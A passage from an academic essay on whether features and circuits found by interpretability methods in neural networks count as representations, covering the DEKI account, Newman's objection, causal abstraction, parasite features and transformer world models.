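
The experiments on OLMo2-7B show how one label can support some inferences and not others. In the early layers, some four-digit numbers that are not dates act like years. We can still infer that copying the value will change the tense, but we can't infer from a high activation that the network has processed a date. Where the accuracy requirement calls for a different label, an inferentialist can keep "year" and state which conclusions it supports, although a label with many exceptions is not very useful.

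The account's demands depend on what counts as a defeater. If any fact that refutes an inference's conclusion counts, known or unknown, then no justified inference has a false conclusion, and a model whose consequences were all false would not represent its target at all. The account would then face the structuralists' problem with misrepresentation. If only known facts count, a reading could be right one day and wrong the next because of a new experiment, though nothing in the network had changed. It seems better to say that the researchers were justified in accepting the reading before the experiment and that it was false all along. But then the truth about the network partly determines whether the reading is right, a role the account gave to justification.

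The account may also presuppose what it is meant to explain, which Khalifa and colleagues call the smuggling objection. Characterisation requires people to interpret parts of a model in terms of the target, and this looks very much like deciding what those parts represent. Khalifa and colleagues think they can describe the practice without assuming any representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sartori argued in 2026 that they struggle to do so. In the table, characterisation is the step where somebody decides that a particular value is "the year", and that decision makes up most of a reading.

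### Unicorns, ether and phlogiston

A painting can show a unicorn even though unicorns don't exist. Nelson Goodman explained this by separating two meanings of "represents". The painting is a *unicorn-representation*, which classifies it by what it shows, but it is not a *representation of a unicorn*, because there is no unicorn for it to denote, or refer to.

Denoting something does not imply showing it, or vice versa. Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, give the example of the word "Europe", which denotes Europe but does not show it as a map does. Maxwell's model of the ether shows the ether, making it an ether-representation, but denotes nothing. Bohr's model of hydrogen does both. The Chicago police have used epidemiological models for crime, so an epidemic-representation can represent something other than an epidemic.

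Suppose a language model has a feature for phlogiston. Someone who labels it "phlogiston" can be classifying the feature, as one classifies the painting, without claiming that it denotes a substance, so the label can be right even though phlogiston never existed. The feature might also denote something real, such as the theory that eighteenth-century chemists held.

We still need to know what makes something a phlogiston-representation. Nobody can see phlogiston in a list of activations the way a viewer can see a unicorn in a painting. Nguyen and Frigg answer that models belong to a kind because of how people interpret them. Their example is a hydraulic machine that the economists Phillips and Newlyn used to model an economy. Its pipes and tanks represent an economy only when someone treats the flow of water as a flow of money and the setting of a valve as a tax rate.

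### How the DEKI account works

Nguyen and Frigg build this idea into an account that, unlike Suárez's, tries to explain how people get from a model to conclusions about its target. They define a model as a pair

M = ⟨X, I⟩

where X is an object, such as the hydraulic machine, and I is an interpretation that pairs properties of X with properties from some domain Z, such as economics. For quantities, I also sets a scale, so that a litre of water might stand for a million units of currency. M represents a target T if and only if it meets four conditions, whose initials give the account its name:

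1. *Denotation*: M denotes T.
2. *Exemplification*: M exemplifies some properties Z₁, …, Zₘ.
3. *Key*: M comes with a key K that converts these into properties Y₁, …, Yₗ.
4. *Imputation*: M's user ascribes at least one of the properties Y₁, …, Yₗ to T.

Something exemplifies a property when it has that property and refers to it. A paint shop's sample card exemplifies royal blue. The card is also rectangular, but it doesn't exemplify being rectangular, because nobody in the shop uses it to show a shape. The hydraulic machine doesn't literally have a tax rate, so Nguyen and Frigg let a model have a property under an interpretation. Under such an interpretation, the machine has a certain tax rate when its valve is at the corresponding setting.

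The key is there because people rarely copy a model's properties straight to the target. Suppose a shipbuilder tows a 1:100 model of a liner to find out how powerful an engine the liner needs. Part of the resistance comes from making waves. In the method that William Froude developed in the nineteenth century, the key for this part is

R_ship = (Δ_ship / Δ_model) × R_model

where R is the wave-making resistance and Δ is the amount of water displaced. Displacement grows with the cube of length, so the builder has to multiply by about a million, not by 100. The builder must also tow the model at a tenth of the liner's speed, since only then do the two make the same pattern of waves. The conclusion about the liner can be correct although its resistance and the model's are very different.

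None of the four conditions requires T to have the properties that the user ascribes to it. M represents T either way, accurately if T has those properties and inaccurately if it doesn't.

### One feature, two targets

A hypothetical sparse autoencoder, trained on one layer of a language model, has a feature that researchers have labelled "flood". The feature has a value of 6 while the language model reads a news report about a town.

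The first target is the network. The object X is the feature in the autoencoder, and the researchers' interpretation I pairs the feature's value with how strongly the network registers flooding. They meet the denotation condition by using the feature, under this interpretation, to refer to the state of one layer at one point in the text. The value of 6 then exemplifies strong registration of flooding. The feature also has an index number and a position on the researchers' screen, but they are not using it to show those.

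The researchers also need a key, since the autoencoder only approximates the layer. A cautious key would convert a feature value of 6 into the claims that the layer's activation vector contains roughly six times the feature's direction and that removing this component would make the model less likely to output words about flooding. The researchers impute these properties to the network when they assert that it has them, and an intervention can show that the assertion is wrong.

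The researchers supply the interpretation and the key, and they impute the claims. The network and the autoencoder supply the value, and the network determines whether the imputed claims are true. A bare label such as "flood" leaves out the key, so two people could accept it and draw different conclusions, one about what the network has read and the other about what it will write.

Suppose the target is the world instead, and an insurer uses the feature's value to denote the condition of the town in a news report. The key now needs two steps, from the activation to the text and from the text to the town. Suppose also that, among local news reports with a value above 5, 70% concern a current flood, 20% recall an old one, and 10% use the word figuratively, as in "a flood of complaints". A sensible key would convert a value above 5 into a 70% chance of a current flood. The insurer could draw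 justified conclusions with this key, even though the label "current flood" is false of 30% of those reports.

The network itself would represent the town only if it satisfied the conditions without the insurer's help.

| Condition | What the insurer supplies | What the network would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Denotation | Chooses the town as the target | Something that ties the state to this town rather than another |
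| Exemplification | Interprets the value and picks it out as the property of interest | Later processing that responds to the value as a sign of flooding |
| Key | Converts the value into a probability of a flood | Later processing that converts the value into consequences, such as closed roads |
| Imputation | Asserts that the town has probably flooded | A difference between treating the flood as real and treating it as part of a story |

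Existing interventions mainly test the middle rows. The experiments on years show that later layers respond to a value and convert it into a choice of tense. To test for denotation, a researcher might swap the names of two towns in a report and check whether the flood's consequences move with the name. A test of imputation could compare a news report with a novel that contains the same sentences. Even if all these tests succeeded, someone could object that exemplifying a property means referring to it for somebody, and that later layers don't count as somebody.

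Millson and Risjord make a different criticism, which applies when people are the users. They argue that DEKI cannot distinguish justified inferences from unjustified ones. An insurer who made up the key would still satisfy all four conditions. Nguyen and Frigg deliberately leave the key for each science to specify and treat accuracy as a separate question, so a reading can represent the network in their sense without being right. The five entitlements are more useful here, because measurement would require the insurer to check the 70% figure against real floods.

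### Whether deep networks are scientific representations at all

Scientists also use whole networks as models, for example to predict the shapes of proteins. Some philosophers doubt that such a network represents proteins the way a scientific model does, because nobody can say what its parts stand for. Emily Sullivan replied in 2023 that this standard is too demanding. Scientists who know how to interpret a highly idealised toy model can learn from it, even though it may bear little resemblance to its target. She argues that deep networks represent their targets in much the same way.

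Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, agrees about the whole network but not about its parts. A network's inputs and outputs plainly stand for things, such as people's heights in centimetres, so the network as a whole has a target. But models differ in how interpretable their components are. In a simple regression, nearly every term has a meaning. A lattice gas automaton, which models a fluid as points moving on a grid, reproduces large-scale flows although hardly any of its parts correspond to parts of a fluid. Duede considers deep networks more like the automaton, because he finds no good reason to believe that their units, layers and weights represent individual aspects of the target.

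One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts the energy involved in forming a chemical compound. Its developers found that the first layer grouped elements by their place in the periodic table, while later layers reflected interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede objects that they assumed the layers had chemical content and then interpreted the patterns to fit. He distinguishes *model-directed* interpretation, which aims to explain how a network arrives at its outputs, from *world-directed* interpretation, which aims to learn about the phenomenon being modeled, and he thinks researchers often slide from one to the other.

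Duede also argues that if every unit helps to represent everything, a unit's contribution is too contingent to have a definite meaning, because retraining the network would change it. This doesn't seem to follow. A map-maker could have used other colours for land and water, but the colours on the finished map still have definite meanings. Duede's case also concerns units and weights, whereas researchers now mostly study directions. Some directions in Othello-GPT correspond to single squares of the board, which is about as fine-grained as a representation could be. But the researchers who found these directions already knew what an Othello board looks like, so they learned about the network and nothing about Othello.

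Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, is more sceptical than either. He criticises applying a generic network to a scientific problem. He accepts that users of such a network can secure relevance and measurement through their choice of data and design, and that they derive conclusions simply by running it. But they lack characterisation, because they have no shared norms for interpreting the network's parts in terms of the target, and so they believe its predictions without such an interpretation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a network used in this way to an oracle, which one can trust only for outside reasons such as a good track record.

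Suárez could reply that any practice of using one thing to draw conclusions about another counts as representation. Kieval thinks this reply risks making "representation" trivial, but he is also unhappy with the alternative of denying that a large class of successful scientific tools represent anything.

Kieval argues that linear probes and activation patching (copying activations from one run of a network into another) explain the wrong thing. They can show that a network uses information about some property and that this information contributes to its predictions. This explains the network, but it does not necessarily give scientists a representation they can use to reason about proteins or the weather.

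He is right that the two aims differ, and for someone who wants to monitor a language model, the network is the right target. But his argument also allows the same work to achieve both aims. If researchers identify a feature in a weather model, establish by intervention what it does, and check it against measurements of the atmosphere, they have a part of the network with an agreed interpretation, and characterisation seems to require nothing more. The check against the atmosphere is still an extra step that patching alone cannot replace.

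Kieval's own solution is to build knowledge of the target into the network's architecture. AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, pushes its estimates of the distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality, which states that the distance from A to C cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Real distances obey this rule, so the constraint gives scientists some reason to expect that the network has learned a structure that proteins have. Kieval calls this *indirect characterisation*. It supports trust in the network as a whole but does not identify what any particular feature stands for, and Kieval acknowledges that the internal representations remain largely inaccessible.

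### Representation as a tool for modelling causes

All of these writers ask what makes something a representation. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, thinks philosophers of neuroscience should instead ask what scientists gain by talking about representations.

If you found a computer on a beach and wanted to know how it works, you could describe its voltages, but you would probably get further by treating some of them as 1s and 0s and some of its circuits as AND-gates. You would then be using logic as a model of the machine's causes and effects. When you say that a circuit represents a logical function, you link a part of the machine to a part of the model. Scholars have studied the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for astronomical calculation, in the same way, describing one of its parts, a pin in a slot, in terms of an irregularity in the moon's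 motion.

Richmond thinks that when neuroscientists say a brain region represents faces, they are proposing a model of how the region turns inputs into outputs. The model is a relation in the environment, between the visible properties of objects and whether those objects are faces. The proposal succeeds only if this causal model is accurate.

Richmond's account can settle some disputes about content. Activity in a rodent's hippocampus correlates with where the animal is and also with which way it is about to turn. The correlation with turning arose only because the animals tended to move to one side as they prepared to turn. Location therefore gives the better causal model, which on Richmond's account is enough to justify saying that the activity represents location.

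He treats error as a form of idealisation. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets, and a model on which the region responds to all and only faces leaves this out. Calling the region's response to an outlet a misrepresentation marks it as a departure from the pattern that scientists mainly want to explain, much as mineralogists call a crystal imperfect when it departs from the standard form. If the departures are informative, scientists can include them in the model. On this view, whether the hypothetical "dog" feature misrepresents a fox at dusk depends partly on what the researchers are trying to explain.

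Richmond does not offer his account as a definition of representation, and he points out that it would fail as one. One person's hippocampus is an excellent model of another's, so by that definition every hippocampus would represent every other.

### What a network does when nobody reads it

One objection to all of these accounts is that a network works the same way whether or not anyone interprets it. Suppose that a language model refuses a dangerous request while nobody is monitoring it, and an engineer later explains that it refused because a feature represented the request as harmful. If the feature represents harm only because researchers find that label useful, the explanation seems to depend on a fact about the researchers. But the model would have refused even if nobody had labelled the feature.

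Richmond's account suggests a reply. A pipe may burst because the temperature fell to 10 degrees Fahrenheit. That explanation works even though people chose the scale, because the number conveys a fact about the pipe's surroundings. Likewise, an engineer can infer from the label "harmful" which requests activate the feature and what follows when it is active. Those causal facts produced the refusal, and they held before anyone described them. Richmond therefore insists that his view is realist. It leaves open whether representation is a special property of brain states, but it holds that the causal structure scientists describe is real.

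The reply needs a standard for when a description gets the causes right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi provide one with their notion of *explanatory faithfulness*. They hold that a trained network contains structure that an ideal explanation of its behaviour would describe, and that interpretability researchers are trying to extract that explanation. An explanation E is faithful to a network over a set of inputs D to the extent that, for inputs in D,

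sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at each layer i

where sᵢ is the intermediate state that E gives for layer i and xᵢ is the network's actual activation there. Matching outputs is a weaker condition, which they call behavioural faithfulness.

Suppose a network computes 2x + 6 by doubling x and then adding 6. An explanation in which it adds 3 first and then doubles would predict every output correctly. For an input of 1, both give 8, but the network's intermediate value is 2 and the explanation's is 4. The explanation is therefore behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful, and an engineer who relied on it to change the intermediate value would get the wrong output.

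Most readings are in words, so researchers must translate them into activations before making this comparison, and a loose enough translation could turn the 4 back into a 2. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that some networks may have memorised answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb, so a faithful explanation of them may not be very interesting. Faithfulness also doesn't guarantee that people can use the explanation. They say their whole field depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. If the conjecture is false, some networks have a faithful explanation that nobody can draw inferences from.

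Faithfulness makes the inferential view more plausible as an account of readings, because the network determines whether the inferences are true, even though researchers choose the questions, the vocabulary and the level of detail. Faithfulness is less helpful for answering whether the network itself took a request to be harmful. A company deciding whether its model knowingly helped a criminal would want to know more than that this description of the model is useful.

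The five entitlements are achievements of a scientific community, whose members can ask whether a conclusion is relevant and withdraw it when they learn of a defeater. A network's later layers only compute the next activation, so an inferentialist has difficulty treating the network as its own reader. Kieval does remark that the user of a network's learned representations is the network, not the scientist. An inferentialist could drop the demand for justification and require only that later layers respond to the state in a way that explains the network's success, but that would be the use view.

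## Whether a structural match can be had for free

The structural view requires a match between a network's internal states and something in the world, and the use view requires the network to use such a match. Both assume that a network could fail to have the match. An argument that the mathematician Max Newman made in 1928 casts doubt on this assumption. Bertrand Russell had claimed that we know little about the physical world beyond its structure. Newman replied that any collection of things has whatever structure we like, provided it has the right number of members.

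### Four activations and four debtors

Take the activations 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and four people called Ann, Bo, Cal and Di. Ann owes money to Bo, Bo owes Cal, Cal owes Ann, and Di owes Ann. Let R′ be the set of these four ordered pairs. Now pair the activations with the people in any way at all, for example f(0.1) = Ann, f(0.3) = Bo, f(0.6) = Cal and f(0.9) = Di, and define a relation on the activations:

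R = {(x, y) : (f(x), f(y)) ∈ R′}

R contains the pairs (0.1, 0.3), (0.3, 0.6), (0.6, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1). By the definition of R, (x, y) is in R exactly when (f(x), f(y)) is in R′, so the activations are isomorphic to the debts.

The argument works for any relation among the four people, not just debts. Four people form 16 ordered pairs, counting each person paired with themselves, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible relations. The same recipe gives a matching relation on the activations for each one, and would fail only if there were a fifth person. So if we learn only that the activations share some structure with the people, we learn only that there are four of each.

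The proof assumes that any set of pairs counts as a relation, as logicians do when they define a structure. But R is a very odd relation among numbers, and nobody would have thought of it without the list of debts.

If we allow only "lower than" on the activations, the proof no longer works. The debts of Ann, Bo and Cal form a circle, but three numbers cannot each be lower than the next all the way around a circle. Of the 65,536 relations, only 24 match "lower than" under some pairing, one for each way to rank four people without ties. Even then, any four different activations match any four different ages, because we can sort both lists and pair them off. So we also need an independent basis for the pairing, such as which person the model was reading about when it produced each activation. Once the pairing is fixed too, only one of the 24 rankings matches, so a match with the people's ages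 would be some evidence of a connection.

Probing experiments fix the pairing in this way, since each activation vector comes from a known input. But they also search for the direction along which to compare the vectors, which restores some of the freedom Newman identified. Four points in three dimensions, not all in one plane, can be projected onto a line in any order we choose, and so can a thousand points in general position in a layer with thousands of dimensions. A probe can therefore correctly order a thousand events it was fitted to even if the layer doesn't represent their order, so it must be tested on events it was not fitted to.

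### Any network, any algorithm

Philosophers of computation ran into a similar problem. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that implementing a program must take more than a mapping from physical states to the program's states, because those mappings are far too easy to find. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an influential answer from David Chalmers. He required the causal relations among a system's parts to mirror the program's transitions, including those that would have occurred if some part had been in a different state. Causal abstraction, which tests a proposed algorithm by swapping internal states between runs of a network, makes this requirement precise.

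Sutter and colleagues proved that the requirement is still too weak if the alignment map, which translates activations into the algorithm's variables, can be any invertible function. Under five assumptions, there is always a map on which every swap gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for finite strings of text.
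2. Different inputs never produce the same activation vector at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that would make the network give it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to lay out the algorithm's variables in order, with one coordinate for each and at least one left over in every layer.
5. The network already gives the right answer to every input.

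Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, almost surely satisfies the second assumption even before training, if we ignore numerical rounding. The third assumption can fail because some models cannot output every word in their vocabulary, but this seems to be rare in practice.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Suppose an algorithm for the hierarchical equality task has a single intermediate variable L, which records whether the first two of the four items are equal.

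1. The network produces only countably many activation vectors on ordinary inputs, while there are uncountably many real numbers. The map can therefore give each vector new coordinates so that no two vectors share a value on any coordinate. Say that the input A A B C gets 0.17 on the coordinate for L and 0.52 on the spare one, and D E F F gets 0.88 and 0.31. Each number alone now identifies the whole input.
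2. Copying L from the second input into the first gives the pair (0.88, 0.52). No ordinary input has this pair, so the map is still free to send it anywhere.
3. The pair identifies both inputs, and this is enough to work out the algorithm's answer. L is 0 in D E F F, and B and C differ, so the answer is "yes".
4. By the third assumption, some activation vector makes the network say "yes". Small changes to that vector will not alter the answer, so there are uncountably many such vectors and plenty are unused. The map translates (0.88, 0.52) back into one of them.
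5. The network runs from there and says "yes", as the algorithm predicted.

The same construction handles every other swap, and induction extends it to later layers. The network never has to compute L. The map alone produces the algorithm's answer, because it is in effect an infinite lookup table that encodes the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues themselves call this a form of extreme overfitting.

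### What trained maps can do

A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing flexibility, using reversible networks for the non-linear maps. On the hierarchical equality network, a flexible non-linear map gave a nearly perfect match in every layer, including the third, where orthogonal maps had done much worse. The variables had appeared easier to find early in the network, but this depended on the choice of map.

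They then tried the same thing on networks with random weights, using a task with two possible answers. With the most flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy (the share of swaps on which network and algorithm agree) reached more than 80%. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumed that the network solves the task, because a network with random weights has not learned it.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on indirect object identification. In this task, a model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm under test has one variable, which records whether the person giving is the one named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the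 task, yet the algorithm could be aligned with models of every size. With random weights, the alignment was 100% accurate at every size. For the two smallest models, its accuracy was lower after training than before, perhaps because their activations for different inputs had become too similar for the map to separate.

During training, the quality of the match depended on the complexity of the map. The 410-million-parameter model began to get the task right at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match throughout, even before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later in training. Linear maps improved roughly as the model did and came close to a perfect match only when it was fully trained. Training seems to bring the relevant information into a form that a simpler map can pick out, which would be worth knowing even if the perfect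 scores are uninformative.

### Why requiring use does not help

Newman's objection alone should not worry a defender of the use view, because no later layer responds to the relation R that we built from the debts. The theorem is a more serious problem because successful swaps were supposed to be the evidence that a network uses a structure, and here every swap succeeds.

Requiring that a network's use of a structure explain its success at a task rules out random networks, which have no success to explain. But it doesn't show which algorithm a network that solves the task is using, because the theorem matches such a network with every algorithm that gives the right answers and fits in the available layers.

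In a small circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard, a variable that has no effect on the output can pass the test. The circuit has two internal values. D₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, and D₂ is the final answer to the hierarchical equality task, computed directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂, and nothing uses D₁. Let L be D₁, and let R be 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. This translation from D₁ and D₂ to L and R is invertible.

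| Run | D₁ | D₂ | L | R | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: only the first pair is equal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Source: only the second pair is equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Base, with L from the source | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |

The algorithm that computes L and R and then compares them also predicts "yes", and it agrees with the circuit on every other swap, even though the circuit never compares L with R. To change L while keeping R the same, the translation has to change D₂. The output copies D₂, so the edit sets the answer directly, whereas copying D₁ alone would have had no effect.

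Geiger, Harding and Icard do not think this refutes causal abstraction. On their definition, a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of admissible translations, and they think the choice of which translations to admit is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. That seems right, but the claim "the network uses L" is then incomplete until someone defends a class of translations.

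Harding's 2023 criteria offer some protection, since they require an edit to leave other properties unchanged. In the proof of the theorem, the coordinate for L encodes the entire input, and the edited vector may lie anywhere in activation space, so the outputs of probes for other properties would probably change a lot after the edit. However, Harding's condition covers only "plausible" probes, so applying it requires a judgment about which probes are plausible.

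### Restricting the map to linear functions

Most researchers allow only linear maps, and this restriction excludes the translation in the table. Under a linear map, the same difference between source and base always produces the same shift in the edited state. In the circuit, changing D₁ from 1 to 0 must raise D₂ on some inputs and lower it on others, so no linear map gets every swap right.

It makes sense to restrict the map to linear functions because a later layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that neuroscientists use linear maps for much the same reason, although some find arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others find them needlessly strict. In the original work on hierarchical equality, researchers could not match the algorithm's variables to sets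 of individual neurons, but they could after rotating the activation space.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the transformer's architecture makes linear structure necessary. Several of its steps are linear. One is the matrix that turns the final activations into scores for words, and another is the copying of information from one position in the text to another. Suppose that such a step reads a feature f, so that for some fixed vector w,

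w · h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c

where h(c) is the activation vector and g turns the feature's value into a number. If f has the same value in two contexts, then w · (h(c₁) − h(c₂)) = 0. The two activation vectors can differ only in directions perpendicular to w, so whatever this step learns about the feature lies along w in every context.

The argument is valid, but it makes a strong assumption, that a linear step can decode the feature. We wanted to know whether this is true of the features a network uses. Every transformer block also contains non-linear steps, and a feature that only those steps use need not lie along one direction.

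Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced its linear output step with a small non-linear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%, against roughly 1% expected by chance. With some random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. Saurez and colleagues take these results as evidence that linear outputs force linear structure. The results are equally evidence that a non-linear component can use activations without that structure, and in an ordinary transformer, non-linear components read the middle layers.

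Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real language models. Sutter and colleagues cite work that found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix, and count this as evidence against linear encoding. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. Part of the disagreement is about what "linear" means, since a circle lies in a plane, and a linear map can isolate that plane even though no single direction in it identifies the day.

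### A linear map that invents a feature

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can match an algorithm to a network that does not implement it. If they never could, we might accept losing some non-linear features by allowing only linear maps.

In one thought experiment, an English language model has a direction n that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Someone adds a neuron g that records the subject's gender, with −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". No later part of the model uses g, so the model behaves as before. In both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", n is −1 and the model continues with "is".

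A linear map can connect the two if its coordinates are u = g and v = n − g. The "man" sentence has u = −1 and v = 0. If we copy u = 1 from the "woman" sentence and keep v at 0, translating back gives n = u + v = 1, and the model continues with "are". Gender now seems to control the number of the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature, because it takes its information from one direction and its effect from another, although the model never connects them.

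In this example, checking the model's ordinary behaviour is enough to reject the algorithm. An algorithm in which women take plural verbs predicts "are" for the "woman" sentence, but the unedited model outputs "is". A parasite would be harder to catch if its predictions agreed with what the model normally does, like the unused copy of a recent year in the interpretability illusion that Makelov and colleagues described.

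This can happen in a real model without an added neuron, because language models often have directions that separate inputs by some property without using it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that distributed alignment search, the usual method for learning a map, found parasite features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that agreement under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful, even with linear maps.

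### Charging for complexity

Researchers could allow non-linear maps but penalize their complexity, so that a match that needs an eight-layer map counts for less than one that needs a rotation. Sutter and colleagues doubt that there is a principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy, and they call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers can assume linearity and risk missing features, or drop the assumption and risk finding whatever they look for.

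The same argument took place earlier over probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn a property for itself from activations that merely identify the input. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in 2019 that they called a control task. To test a probe that sorts words into nouns, verbs and so on, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels have no basis in the language, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. The difference

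selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

is high when the probe does well on the real labels but cannot memorise arbitrary ones.

Arora and colleagues applied control tasks to causal abstraction in 2024. For example, one could test a map against an algorithm that gives the right answer to ordinary inputs but arbitrary answers after a swap. By the theorem, an unrestricted map would match this algorithm perfectly, so its selectivity would be zero. A control task is therefore a good way to detect a map that is too powerful, but it is less useful against parasite features, since a linear map might be unable to fit arbitrary answers and still connect two unrelated directions.

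Other researchers proposed plotting a probe's accuracy against its complexity, or measuring the length of the shortest message that describes the probe and uses it to convey the labels. The second proposal would heavily penalise the map in the proof, because describing that map includes describing the algorithm. But Sutter and colleagues say the debate over probes was never settled. Their own results suggest reporting the whole curve of accuracy against complexity. On the indirect object task, the accuracy of the eight-layer map hardly differs between a trained model and a random one, whereas the simplest map that suffices distinguishes them well.

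### Comparing with a random network

A more direct check is to repeat the analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. If the match is just as good there, training did not produce it. The year direction in OLMo2-7B passes this test, but the eight-layer maps for the indirect object task fail it completely.

Sparse autoencoders need the same comparison. Heap and colleagues found that automatic descriptions can score well even on random structure, and the theorem's second assumption helps explain why. A transformer with random weights almost surely gives every text its own activation vectors, so it scrambles the text without losing any of it. An autoencoder trained on those vectors could well find a direction that responds to the word "coffee". The label "coffee" would then meet the accuracy requirement, because it correctly describes what activates the feature, but it would describe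 the text rather than anything the network had learned.

The comparison can also miss information that the trained network uses. A trained network might rely on information available before training, such as which word it has just read. A probe for that word would do equally well on the trained and untrained networks, so subtracting one score from the other would wrongly suggest that the probe had found nothing. For claims that a network uses some information, it is better to compare the effects of interventions than probe scores.

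A comparison with random weights can't help choose between two algorithms that both fit the trained network and both fail on the random one. Testing the alignment map on unfamiliar inputs is more informative. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with another set. A lookup table would also do badly on this test, since it has no entries for new names. The map did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed the problem. The test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that is irrelevant to the algorithm.

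### Relations chosen in advance

The oldest kind of reply to Newman is that not every set of pairs should count as a relation. "Lower than" is a natural relation among activations, unlike the one we built from the debts. If only natural relations count, a match again requires more than the right number of items.

Requiring the relations to be natural helps only if we can explain what makes a relation natural without appealing to the match. The network's later layers provide a partial answer. They respond to weighted sums of activations, so the order of states along a direction can affect them in a way that an arbitrary list of pairs cannot. Under this criterion, the researcher no longer chooses which relations count as natural. But it still allows a great many directions, and parasite features show that the network may not use a given combination of natural directions.

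The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a single target can have different structures under different descriptions. A researcher could therefore also get a match by choosing a description of the world that fits the network. To prevent this, the researcher should name the relation to be matched, such as order or distance from the present, before anyone looks at the activations.

Saurez and colleagues come close to this with a probe that needs no fitting. To find a direction for France, they run the word "France" through the model, record the activations, and subtract the average for all the countries in the test. They then test whether indirect descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" lie in that direction. In a related check, they compared the activations for each class's name with the average activations for its indirect examples in each attention head, a component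 that moves information between positions. In Llama 3 8B, the name was more similar to examples of its own class than to those of other classes in 86% to 98% of the heads, depending on which of four sets of concepts they tested. Since nobody adjusted the directions to produce this match, Newman's objection has little force against it. The match does not show whether the model uses those directions, but an intervention along a direction fixed in this way would be much harder to dismiss than one along a direction selected for its effects.

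## Whether a feature can be wrong about the world

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that any account of scientific representation must allow an inaccurate representation to still count as a representation. So when a network makes a mistake, researchers can look for an inaccurate representation as well as a missing one.

Suppose a delivery robot drives into a wall. It may have an internal state that represents its position but has the wrong value, which is misrepresentation. It may have no state that represents its position, which is non-representation. Or it may have a state that correctly represents something else, such as the direction of the depot, and carries no information about walls. The crash looks the same in each case, but correcting the value of the position state would help only the robot that misrepresents its position. This is the idea behind Harding's misrepresentation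 criterion.

### A street map rebuilt from wrong turns

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes transformers trained on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as "north" or "southwest". The models never saw the true map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and some from random walks. On new rides, nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and linear probes recovered the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases.

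Vafa and colleagues argued that legal next moves are weak evidence that a model has learned a map. In a version of Connect-4 with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, where players just fill the board, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board. They proposed tests based on longer sequences. One of these, called compression, checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. The model trained on random walks passed this test in only half of the cases, and the other models passed in 10% or less.

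Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that the random-walk model's routes implied. The drawing needed streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. They also tested detours. When they replaced 10% of a shortest-route model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%. The random-walk model did much better, with 51% of its routes still valid when they replaced 75% of its turns. They concluded that the models' maps were incoherent.

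Earlier work had inferred the maps from behaviour. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and found an accurate map. They built a feature for each intersection by averaging the activation vectors from many visits to it and subtracting the overall average. On held-out rides, these features identified 99.6% of intersections at least nine times out of ten. To test for streets, they inserted an intersection's feature, gave the model a move and checked which feature grew most. The correct next intersection's feature grew most for 77% of streets and was among the top five for 93%.

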